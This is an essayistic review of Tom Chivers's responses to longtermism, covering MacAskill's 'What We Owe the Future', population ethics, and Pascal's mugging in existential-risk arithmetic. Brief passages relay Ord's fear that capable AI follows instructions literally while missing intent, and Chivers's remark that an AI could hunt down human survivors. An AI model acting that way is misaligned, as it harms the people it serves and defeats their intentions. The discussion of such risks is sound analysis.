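# Tom Chivers on longtermism and William MacAskill's "What We Owe the Future"

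## Tom Chivers and MacAskill's argument for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that people alive today should treat making the distant future go better as a key moral priority. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case for it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers. He helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others that do the most good. He once thought this meant focusing on the world's poorest people, until others persuaded him of longtermism.

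Tom Chivers is a British science journalist who writes about longtermism as an interested outsider. According to his author page, *Tom Chivers*, he spent seven years at the Telegraph and three at BuzzFeed, went freelance in 2018, and became lead writer of Semafor's newsletter Flagship. His first book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), later retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, is about superintelligent AI and the rationalists. The rationalists are a mostly online community of people who try to reason better, many of whom fear what such AI could do. He then wrote *How to Read Numbers* (2021) with his cousin, the economist David Chivers, and *Everything Is Predictable* (2024), about Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. He accepts part of the general case for longtermism but distrusts conclusions that rest on very large numbers.

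### The three premises

MacAskill argues from three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better. To support the first, he adapts an example from Derek Parfit, a philosopher who shaped the modern study of future generations. A hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail, and a child will later cut herself on the shards unless the hiker cleans them up. The hiker has the same reason to do so whether the child would be hurt next week or in a hundred years. MacAskill allows that we may give extra weight to family and friends, and that we owe something to contemporaries whose work benefits us. But he thinks future people can still matter a great deal, just as strangers matter to someone who loves her own children more.

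MacAskill argues that future people should be a priority because they are numerous and neglected. If saving ten people from a fire is better than saving one, then trillions of people have a very large claim on our attention, provided we can do something for them. Hardly anyone acts for them now, since they cannot vote, lobby or trade with us. MacAskill adds that we live at an unusually good time to act. Suppose the world economy grew by 2 percent a year, a little slower than it does today, for another ten thousand years. It would then be 10⁸⁶ times its present size, but there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. Growth like ours must therefore be brief, and he thinks institutions and values are easier to change during it than they will be afterwards.

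Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that the three premises do not entail the conclusion. Philosophers matter too, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, yet nobody would infer that helping philosophers is a key priority of our time. Plant is right that the three premises alone are not enough. Adding premises about scale and neglect distinguishes future people from philosophers, who are few and can speak up for themselves, but it doesn't show how the far future ranks against other causes. Plant also complains that MacAskill neither defines "key priority" nor compares the far future with an established cause such as global poverty, and both do seem to be missing from the book.

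*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, argues for strong longtermism, the claim that in many situations the long-run effects of an action matter more than anything else about it. In his 2022 book, MacAskill defends only the weaker view that the far future is one key priority among others and deserves much more effort than it gets. Krister Bykvist, who was one of MacAskill's supervisors, likes the book on the whole, but in his review *What We Owe The Future* he doubts that the weaker view can stay so modest. MacAskill wants to keep the ordinary moral rules that people may favor those close to them and that nobody may violate rights for the greater good. Bykvist asks how much more we could do for the future before we ran into those rules, and finds that MacAskill says little about the trade-off.

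### Eighty trillion people

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000, so a typical lifespan would leave us another 700,000, as MacAskill told NPR in *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now?* (2022). He calculates that if the population stays at its present size for that long, eighty trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person now alive.

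At the current world average lifespan of 73 years, a population of eight billion needs about 110 million births a year to replace itself. Over 700,000 years that makes 77 trillion people, which rounds to MacAskill's number. The Conversation gives 9.1 trillion for a world whose population fell to one billion, and eight times that is 73 trillion, so the two calculations roughly agree. In Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also writes that even with a tenth of today's population, over 99 percent of all humans would be yet to come. This is slightly too high as a share of people, which is nearer 98.5 percent, with about 7.7 trillion yet to come against the 117 billion who have already lived. The 99 percent is right for years of life, because most past lives were short.

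The assumptions are less certain than the arithmetic, because humans are not typical mammals. We could destroy ourselves within a few centuries, or we could use technology and planning to survive threats that would wipe out any other species. MacAskill thinks the uncertainty is lopsided, since a future population could be at most eight billion smaller than ours but could be larger by any amount. He also considers a future in which humanity stays on Earth for as long as the planet is habitable. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, he puts that at 500 million years, a deliberately cautious choice given published estimates of up to 1.3 billion. At today's population, that would mean some 50 quadrillion people, or more than six million for each of us. (The book gives "a million," which is lower than its own assumption implies.) All of these figures are possible sizes of the future,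 given without probabilities.

### Survival and lasting values

We can help these people in two ways. One is to make sure they exist, by preventing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The other is to improve the world they will live in, especially the values that govern it. MacAskill assesses an effect by multiplying its significance (how much better things are while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway). Even a very good reform scores close to zero if it was bound to happen.

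MacAskill's main example of a lasting improvement in values is the abolition of slavery. Britain gave up slavery while it was still hugely profitable, and the price of sugar rose by about half. Between 1807 and 1867 the country spent almost 2 percent of its national income each year on suppressing the slave trade. Economic interest doesn't explain this well, and MacAskill tentatively credits the campaigners, beginning with a few eighteenth-century Quakers. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Book Review*, agrees that the campaigners brought abolition forward but isn't sure that slavery would otherwise have survived to the present. Plant supposes, generously in his view, that they ended it 300 years early, which would be a magnificent achievement but would cover 0.03 percent of a million years.

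This is a serious problem for the historical part of the case, because the example has to establish contingency, and historians disagree about it. MacAskill's better answer is value lock-in, his term for one set of values becoming entrenched for a very long time. His chief candidate for causing this is advanced AI. A reform that came only decades sooner than it otherwise would have could last indefinitely if it was in place just in time for the lock-in. The argument does not require any past reformer's influence to have lasted a million years, but it does depend on an event that has not yet happened.

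### Why extinction is a harder case

Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. If ten billion people were alive, the first war would kill 9.9 billion of them, and the second would kill only 100 million more. Yet Parfit thought that going from near-extinction to extinction was a far greater loss than going from peace to near-extinction, because extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived afterwards from existing.

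If everyone dies, though, those future people will never exist, so nobody will suffer the loss of their lives. Whether their absence is bad is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the eighty-trillion estimate, people alive today account for about 0.01% of the lives that extinction would cut short or prevent. If only people alive today count, extinction is still a catastrophe, but the argument can no longer rely on the enormous number of future lives.

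Many people's first thought is that adding a person to the world is, in itself, neither good nor bad. In a well-known slogan, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality favors making people happy and is indifferent about making happy people. John Broome, one of MacAskill's teachers, calls this the intuition of neutrality, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga note in *The structure of critical sets*.

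In Alexander's retelling, MacAskill's case against the intuition begins with a child whose whole life would be agony. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create her. If misery counts against creating someone, it would be strange for happiness to count for nothing. In a second, tighter argument, the child's condition is made gradually milder until creating her is exactly as good as having no child. Having a healthy child is better than having a child with that condition, which is why doctors treat a vitamin deficiency in pregnancy. Having a healthy child is therefore also better than having no child.

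The inference works if, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. MacAskill says in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* that he assumes this to keep the discussion manageable. A defender of neutrality can reject the assumption and hold that a new happy life is neither better than no new life, nor worse, nor exactly as good, just as it may be impossible to rank a fine novel against a fine symphony. Then the healthy child can be better than the sick one without being better than no child. But suppose a policy makes everyone now alive slightly worse off and also brings many new people into the world. If the new lives make the two outcomes impossible to rank, we can no longer say that the policy made things worse, even though neutrality was supposed to mean that extra people make no moral difference.

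### The repugnant conclusion

Giving up neutrality also has drawbacks. The simplest alternative is the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being in it. Parfit's famous objection to this view can be shown with a handful of people, though Alexander uses populations in the billions. On the scale used here, 100 is the best possible life and zero is a life on the line between worth living and not.

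| World | People and well-being | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and very happy | 5 at 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Unequal | 5 at 100 and 5 at 80 | 90 | 900 |
| Equal | 10 at 95 | 95 | 950 |
| Vast and barely happy | 100,000 at 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Adding five people with excellent lives hurts nobody, so the unequal world seems no worse than the small one. Leveling the ten people at 95 raises both the average and the total, and removes an inequality that no one had earned, so the equal world seems better still. Repeat the two moves often enough, in small enough steps, and you arrive at a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. (Alexander stops at a trillion people at 0.01, which is actually too few. To match his starting world of five billion people at 100 takes fifty trillion.)

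The obvious repairs also have ugly results. If we go by average well-being, then when five people are in torment at −100, adding five more at −90 is an improvement. If a new life improves the world only when it is above some critical level, say 10, then adding a hundred people at 5, all of them glad to be alive, counts as a loss of 500. Adding one person in agony at −100 counts as a loss of only 110, so it is better to create the one in agony. Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems showing that every theory in this area must give up something that looks compelling. MacAskill concludes that the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory, and he signed a public statement saying so with 28 other philosophers. He settles on a critical level that is low but above zero, which Plant regards as practically the same as the total view.

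Alexander would stay in the small, very happy world and decline the first step, attractive as it looks, because he is surer that the destination is bad than that every step is good. That seems a reasonable way to treat a clash of intuitions, but it's harder to turn into a rule. He first suggested that creating people with good but below-average lives is neutral to slightly bad. If it is even slightly bad, creating enough such lives will be worse than creating one life of torment, which is the same problem that critical levels have. He later fell back on prohibiting the creation of miserable lives and leaving the creation of happy ones optional, but MacAskill's argument about the healthy child applies again to that view.

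### Hypothetical people

Plant objects to how MacAskill presents this argument. The child on the trail will exist whatever the hiker does, but most people of the far future are hypothetical, since their existence depends on our choices. A reader who accepts that "future people count" might not accept that "hypothetical people count." Bykvist similarly points out that one can care about everyone who will exist in any case and still see no loss in a happy life that never starts, because nobody is better off existing than not existing. MacAskill's opening premise, however plausible, therefore cannot show that extinction is bad for the sake of the people it would prevent from existing. For that he needs the later chapter on population ethics, which both reviewers find brief.

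His best reply is that the child in agony is hypothetical too. Anyone who thinks it wrong to create her already counts hypothetical lives when they are bad, and so needs a reason not to count good ones. Philosophers including Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts have tried to give one, so the reply shows that the neutral view needs a defence but does not refute it.

Plant also raises the non-identity problem. Any large policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations it leads to a different set of people. For example, Bob might exist if we adopt the policy and Angela if we don't. Adopting it doesn't make Angela's life better, because she never exists, and it doesn't make Bob's better, because he would otherwise have had no life. Strictly speaking, then, the premise that we can make future people's lives go better is false. But the same reasoning implies that a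 generation would do nothing wrong by poisoning the groundwater for the next thousand years, as long as its victims owed their existence to the poisoning, and few people would accept that. MacAskill can restate his premise to say that we can ensure whoever lives later lives well. Someone who thinks extra happy people add no value can accept this, because Angela's world and Bob's may hold the same number of people. The case for improving lasting values can therefore succeed even if the case for preventing extinction fails.

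For readers who are not certain of the total view, MacAskill recommends a compromise between the moral theories they find plausible, based on how confident they are in each and how much is at stake if it is true. Bykvist objects that the stakes under common-sense morality are never as large as eighty trillion lives, so even a reader who thought the total view probably wrong could end up following it on almost every question about the far future.

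## What Chivers accepts and what he doubts

Chivers was considering arguments of this kind well before *What We Owe the Future* came out. In March 2020 he reviewed *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for the British weekly The Spectator. The book is about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Later that year he told a newsletter interviewer that he found the case for working on such risks legitimate but was uneasy about where it led, and that he gave his own money to fight malaria and parasitic worms.

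### The review of "The Precipice"

In *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, Chivers (2020) calls Ord's book splendid and powerful. He opens with a story he hadn't come across while writing his own book. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American air force captain on Okinawa received orders to launch nuclear missiles. The captain refused because the military should have moved to its highest state of alert first. He also sent two men to the next launch center with orders to shoot the lieutenant in charge if he tried to launch without confirmation. Other veterans of the missile units dispute the story. Chivers also mentions a high-security British laboratory that let foot-and-mouth virus escape through a leaky pipe, which started a second outbreak.

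These stories are good evidence that careful institutions make dangerous mistakes, but weaker evidence about extinction. Chivers reports, with some surprise, that Ord thinks even a nuclear war would probably have left survivors, and that climate change is unlikely to make the planet uninhabitable.

Ord also uses Parfit's comparison between near-extinction and extinction. Chivers writes that Ord "points out" how much worse extinction would be, and raises no objection. He adds that we could live for a billion years on this planet, or for billions more on others. He doesn't ask whether people who never come to exist have lost anything, a question Plant and Bykvist press MacAskill on. But this is a short review of a long book, so his silence is poor evidence that he considered the question and sided with the total view.

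Chivers may not need the total view to have a reason to prevent extinction. He found the last part of Ord's book, on what humanity could still become, moving and poetic. He liked that Ord loves the human race, admires what it has done to understand the universe and reduce poverty and disease, and wants it to carry on. Someone who thinks an extra happy life adds no value can still be sorry to see all of that end. This is a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't involve counting future lives, though it's hard to say how strong it is.

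Chivers repeats Ord's argument that we face greater dangers from ourselves than from nature. Ord estimates that our species is about 2,000 centuries old, though MacAskill's figure of 300,000 years would make it 3,000. If asteroids, supernovae and other natural events had a 1 percent chance of wiping us out in any given century, our chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 540 million. The argument is much less decisive about smaller risks. At one in a thousand per century, we would still have had about a 14 percent chance of surviving this long. So the natural risk is almost certainly well below 1 percent a century, but we can infer very little from our survival about technologies that are a few decades old or don't exist yet.

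Ord worries most about risks such as engineered pandemics and AI. Chivers passes on his warning that gifted undergraduates may soon be able to engineer a pandemic, and his point that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. On AI, Chivers reports Ord's fear that very capable systems will follow their instructions literally but miss what was intended. Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, which Chivers likens to Russian roulette.

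Chivers's one reservation is about what to do. Nobody can learn by trial and error how to avoid something that can happen only once. It is also hard to get billions of people in hundreds of countries to accept direct costs for an indirect benefit. Chivers finds Ord's answers "woolly" at times, perhaps unavoidably, because Ord recommends prudence and caution without making clear what governments should do. This matters for MacAskill's argument too, since his third premise is that we can make future people's lives go better. Spending the next million pounds on an enormous risk can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it, although it may be worth funding research into how to do so.

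### Following the mathematics

Chivers gave the interview in the second half of 2020. He mentions a dispute "earlier this year" between Scott Alexander and the New York Times, which began in June 2020 when Alexander took down his blog because the paper planned to print his real name. The interview took place before the paper ran its article in February 2021. *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, according to 80,000 Hours (2022), the careers organization that MacAskill co-founded. So Chivers was responding to an older version of the argument, which he associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

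He knew that version well. In about 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the Telegraph, and some rationalists wrote to him because he seemed to have understood it. Two years later he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, for an article about a computer's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that article led to his first book. He described himself as on the fringe of the community, but said that when he disagrees with either Paul Crowley or Anna Salamon, two of its members, his first thought is that he's probably wrong.

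The interviewer asked whether work on existential risk, such as AI safety research, addresses the biggest problem facing humanity. Chivers called this a tricky question, but said the argument is "legitimate" if you follow the mathematics. Bostrom had estimated how many people could ever live if we avoid extinction. With a number like that, even a slight reduction in the risk has a larger expected benefit than anything else you could do with your life. On MacAskill's later figure of eighty trillion future people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 80,000 lives on average. Chivers said he was sympathetic to this argument, and that it could be rational to work on AI even if the chance of disaster was very low.

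Chivers calls the mathematics legitimate, but this commits him only to the view that the answer follows if the inputs are right. The inputs are the number of people who could live, how much their lives count, and how far a particular piece of work would reduce the risk. Chivers didn't defend any of these. The last is especially hard to know, and it was the subject of his complaint about Ord's prescriptions.

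He then said that the argument always reminded him of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of a vast reward seems to oblige a person to accept an absurd bargain. In his version, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return it tomorrow with ten times as much money in it. You refuse, so the stranger offers a billion or a trillion times as much, and at some point the expected value is high enough that you should hand it over. Chivers thought this was obviously silly, and he sometimes wondered whether people who work on AI safety and existential risk were making the same mistake.

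Chivers expressed this only as a suspicion. He didn't say which step of the argument was wrong, and he added that the work wasn't mad and that he was glad some people were doing it. Alexander treats the repugnant conclusion similarly. This is a sensible response to an argument that proves too much, but it doesn't help us decide which other arguments to distrust. Chivers had also just written about risks of one in six, which are far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging, and he didn't explain in the interview how the two fit together.

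Chivers seems to hedge deliberately. He said that in his journalism he tries to set one line of evidence against another, and that he was flattered when someone told him he never seemed to reach a conclusion.

### Malaria, worms and research institutes

Chivers was more definite about his own donations. When he donates to effective altruist organizations, he chooses GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and he is happy that the money goes to malaria prevention and deworming instead of AI. He reasoned that AI safety research is important, but that his money wouldn't make the difference for large research institutes, whereas it would in the fight against malaria.

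This reason has nothing to do with Pascal's mugging. A donor might be sure that AI is the most important problem, but if an AI institute has plenty of money and can't find enough good researchers, another £500 would do little there. She should give it to someone else, perhaps a malaria charity. A donor who thinks longtermism is nonsense might give to the same charity, so we can't work out what Chivers thinks of the argument from where he gives.

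The reason isn't obviously a good one, however. An ordinary donation is also a tiny part of the budget of a big malaria charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation, Chivers's example. The foundation can use a little more money to buy a few more bed nets, which cost a few dollars each, whereas an institute can't hire a fraction of a researcher. But suppose that a researcher costs £100,000 a year and each donor gives £500. Then about one donation in 200 will allow the institute to hire somebody, and no donor knows in advance which one. On average, each donation still pays for a two-hundredth of a researcher's work for a year.

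So the size of his donation can't settle the matter. Chivers could say that the institutes are short of something other than money. That may well have been true of the largest ones in 2020, though a private donor could have looked for smaller projects. Or he could say he doesn't want to pay for a small chance of making a large difference. In that case, his practical reason for giving to malaria charities would depend after all on the same distrust of small chances that made him think of the mugging.

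He also said that with a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation you know that a set amount of money will save a life. That is roughly right for bed nets, which researchers have tested in many randomized trials, although the cost of saving a life is an average over thousands of nets, so no single donor can count on it. But GiveWell has written that deworming might have a huge impact or close to none. Its supporters hope that children treated for worms will earn more as adults, and the evidence for this comes from very few studies. By giving to deworming as well as malaria, Chivers was already accepting a gamble, though one with far better odds than the mugger offers and one that further trials could help to settle.

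### Since MacAskill's book

Chivers does not appear to have published any comment on *What We Owe the Future*, or on longtermism by name since the book came out. But he has continued to discuss human extinction, and by 2023 he described the danger from AI as considerably more likely than he had in the interview.

Leslie (2023) spoke to Chivers for *FLASHPOINTS #10* in the week when about a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Chivers said AI's threat to humanity gets less serious attention than it should because it sounds like science fiction, or like a way for technology companies to avoid talking about bias and inequality. He thought algorithmic bias was a real problem too, but that this didn't make it foolish to talk about catastrophe.

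He went through the range of expert opinion. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic about the pace of AI, had signed the letter and thought that even a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe deserved attention. Alexander put the chance of catastrophe at 33 percent, and Yudkowsky had more or less announced that we had already lost. AI researchers tended to say between 5 and 15 percent. In the Spectator, Chivers had written that researchers saw about a one in 20 chance of AI causing human extinction. Now he warned that some of them might be including other very bad outcomes in their answers. He said many of the people he took seriously put the chance at one in 36 or higher, at least as likely as rolling two ones with a pair of dice.

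In the 2020 interview, Chivers had talked about a danger that might be very unlikely to arise but would matter enormously if it did. A chance of one in 36 is not very low, so although he may have been as wary of tiny probabilities as before, he no longer needed one to explain why AI worried him.

He also agreed with Leslie that AI is a bigger existential threat than climate change, and that the public wrongly pays more attention to climate change. As he understood the mainstream forecasts, climate change will leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been, but the typical person in 2100 will still be better off than the typical person was in 2000. He allowed for a small chance that the forecasts are badly wrong. He thought nuclear war would leave humanity in a much worse state for 50 or 100 years without ending it, whereas an AI could hunt down the survivors. Ord had drawn the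 same distinction between a terrible disaster and a final one, which Chivers had reported three years earlier. However, Leslie had introduced the subject as a threat to people alive today, and the odds Chivers quoted would alarm even someone who cared only about them.

Global poverty and extinction, both interests of his, come up on the podcast he presents with the psychologist Stuart Ritchie. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Science Fictions* lists episodes on the two subjects a week apart in September 2023. In the first, they examined new criticism of studies of cash transfers, a form of aid that many effective altruists favor. In the second, Ritchie played the skeptic about an AI apocalypse and Chivers answered him. In The Studies Show's *Episode 59* (2024), they discussed supervolcanoes and "mirror life," hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules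 in living things, which a group of scientists had just said nobody should ever create. GiveWell sponsored that episode and offered to match first-time donations of up to $100. The 2020 interview remains Chivers's clearest statement about where he gives his own money, since the sponsorship isn't evidence of where he gives now.

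## Whether very large numbers can carry the argument

Chivers suspected that the case for work on existential risk shares a fault with Pascal's mugging, but he didn't say what the fault was. Both arguments rely on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This is often a sensible way to decide. A one in ten chance of saving fifty people saves five on average, so it beats saving three for certain. But the method becomes unreliable when somebody can raise the value of an outcome faster than we can lower the probability we assign to it.

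### The mugger's arithmetic

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number has one more arrow. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that gave hypotheses lower probabilities the longer their descriptions were. The stranger can describe his threat in a sentence, so its probability, though tiny, would not be low enough to offset the number of people threatened. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

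In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to return ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet the next day if Pascal hands it over. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he will. When the mugger raises his offer to two thousand times, Pascal reasonably replies that the chance is now much lower, because he doubts that the man has so much money.

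Chivers also tells the story with money, and the same answer applies to that version. If your wallet holds £50, a trillion times as much is £50 trillion, around half of what the world produces in a year. A stranger who promises you £50 trillion isn't offering a better bet than one who promises £500.

Bostrom's mugger therefore offers happy days instead of money, saying he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any number of them. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will keep any such promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so 10 quadrillion extra days would make the bargain exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected return is now a hundred days for a wallet worth one, so he hands it over. He might have done better not to agree to a single probability for every possible promise, because this let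 the mugger choose the reward afterwards.

### What a dollar has to do

In the longtermist argument, the future population takes the place of the happy days. Suppose that a donor can give a dollar either to a malaria charity or to work on preventing extinction. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 and $5,500, with the Against Malaria Foundation at the top of that range. At a round $5,000, a dollar saves 0.0002 of a life. If we avoid extinction, eighty trillion people may live after us, on MacAskill's cautious estimate. Counting each of those lives as equal to one saved today, the dollar does more good against extinction if it lowers the risk by more than

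0.0002 ÷ 80,000,000,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸,

or about 2.5 in a billion billion. For larger sums, a billion dollars spent on malaria would save 200,000 lives at this price. A billion spent on extinction would match that if it had one chance in 400 million of saving humanity.

Bostrom's population estimates are far larger. David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes a conservative one of 10¹⁶ lives, which excludes space settlement and minds that run on computers. Even on that estimate, Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. His estimate including space settlement and digital minds is 10⁵² lives.

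| Future lives | Break-even reduction for $1 | Break-even reduction for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 80 trillion (MacAskill) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 400 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom, conservative) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 50 billion |
| 10⁵² (Bostrom, with digital minds) | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

The required effect shrinks by a factor of more than 10³⁸ between the first row and the last, although we have learned nothing about what the money would do. The mugger gained in the same way by raising his offer.

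Nobody can measure effects this small. Researchers tested bed nets by giving them to some communities and not others, and comparing how many children died. To test a dollar at the first break-even point this way, we would need about 400 million billion pairs of worlds before we could expect one extra world to survive, but we have only one. GiveWell, by contrast, can check its estimates against events. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. Before making the grant, its staff checked a national survey, which showed that malaria infections had fallen about as much as they had predicted. They also paid a local firm to ask households whether earlier nets had arrived.

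Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome, and that we sometimes have good reason to treat such a probability as zero. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a further problem with rough estimates, the optimizer's curse. If you choose whichever option looks best, you will tend to choose one you have overestimated, and rougher estimates make this worse. A donor who compares bed nets with a hundred speculative projects will probably find one that looks better than nets, even if none of them is.

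In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill replies that malaria donors don't know the full effects of their donations either. Trials show that nets save children, but not how those children's survival will affect the far future. If most value lies there, nobody gets useful feedback, and the claim that the distant effects of saving a life cancel out is itself bold. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to maximize value over all time. It is weaker against a donor like Chivers, who wants to know that his money has done some good, because the nets will have saved children whatever happens later.

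### Small risks and small contributions

A reader who commented on Chivers's interview in the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter thought Chivers was misusing the term "Pascal's mugging", which the reader said concerns probabilities below about one in a trillion. The *Pascal's mugging* entry at the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, also says people misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever the odds.

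The complaint is correct about the chance of a catastrophe, since Ord's estimate of one in six is far higher than one in a trillion. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that when its author asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, they gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and occasionally 99. The author's own guess was about 1 percent, roughly the share of people who have red hair.

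But the chance that one donation prevents a catastrophe is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, quotes an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Spread evenly, that is one in 100 trillion for each dollar. This is 4,000 times the break-even chance for eighty trillion lives, so on their estimate the dollar is very well spent. Yet a donor would have to give $100 to have a one in a trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe, and the break-even chance is one-fortieth of the chance Pascal gave the mugger. By the commenter's own standard, then, Chivers could reasonably think of a mugging when he decided where to send his money, even if the danger from AI was large.

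Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that we routinely and sensibly act on chances as low as one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still practice for it, and nobody considers that unreasonable. Astronomers look for asteroids on course for Earth, although Lewis puts the chance of a "planet killer" between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

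Lewis also shows that a risk can look negligible or serious depending on how we divide it up. He estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of serious injury, which you could dismiss at each crossing. But if you crossed one road a day like this for 80 years, you would have about a one in five chance of being seriously hurt. A rule of ignoring small chances would therefore be bad advice, because it would tell you never to look.

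MacAskill's position is similar. He concedes that philosophers have found no decision theory that ignores minute chances of enormous rewards without having some other unacceptable consequence. He thinks longtermists can leave the puzzle unsolved because the chances that concern them are much larger. He put the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic this century at about 0.5 percent, similar to his lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. He wears a seatbelt even for a one-mile drive, where he puts the chance of death at one in 300 million. He compares a single person's contribution to joining a protest. He thinks protesters should ask whether the whole movement has a good chance of changing policy, since it would be odd if the movement ought to march but every member ought to stay at home.

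This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore all small chances, and it identifies a real difference from the mugging. Votes and donations can add up, but if a million people paid Bostrom's mugger, the chance that he could and would keep his promises would still be one in 10 quadrillion. AI safety research falls somewhere in between, because more money buys more research but won't make it work if the whole approach is mistaken.

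The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, commenting on Lewis's post, suggested that the size of a probability matters less than where it comes from. If astronomical records supported a one in a trillion chance that a new telescope would save humanity, we should take that figure at face value. But we should be suspicious of a probability that somebody has more or less made up, because it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This seems a better test than a fixed cutoff, especially as nobody agrees where to put one. Thorstad lists proposals ranging from about one in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet's) to five in 10 quadrillion.

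On this test, the seatbelt is a poor comparison. We know the risk of a one-mile drive because people drive billions of miles and some of them crash. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of one in 100,000 is an informed guess about something nobody has ever seen happen. Lewis answers such doubts by lowering the estimate, if necessary by several orders of magnitude, and then accepting the result. That is reasonable, provided we can say roughly how far to lower it.

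### A mugging without magic

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour (2020) replaces the Seventh Dimension with a pub. A stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that humanity will die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The stranger says that a secret organization is about to release a deadly disease, and that the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on. Pascal gives the plague story a one in a billion chance and the brewery story a one in a million chance, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion.

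The reward is much less fanciful. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and if a billion people lived on it at any one time, there would be ten quadrillion lives to come. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that some later catastrophe is 99 percent likely to cut that future short. This leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (Balfour's mugger says two hundred, an arithmetical slip.) Even if there were only eighty trillion future lives, the £2 would save 0.08 of a life before Pascal's discount, well over a hundred times what it would save if spent on bed nets.

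Once the mugger has his beer, he warns Pascal that every choice Pascal makes will be like this. If Pascal drives to one grocery shop, he will pass a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal replies that this shop has calming blue packaging, while its rival has bright orange, which might provoke some future leader into a rash decision. Both stories are absurd, but the two risks are unlikely to cancel out exactly, and any difference between them, multiplied by ten quadrillion lives, matters more than the groceries.

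A longtermist can answer that Pascal invented his probabilities on the spot, whereas people who work on pandemics know a lot about vaccines and viruses. That is true, and it is a good reason to fund their work before buying the pint. But this reason depends on what we know about the work. Ten quadrillion lives are at stake in both cases, so we can't use that number to decide which story to believe.

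### High risk and a short future

Thorstad questions whether we should expect so many future people. His *High risk, low reward* points to a tension between two beliefs longtermists often hold, that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. If risk is high and stays high, humanity won't last long, and preventing one catastrophe mostly leaves us to face the next.

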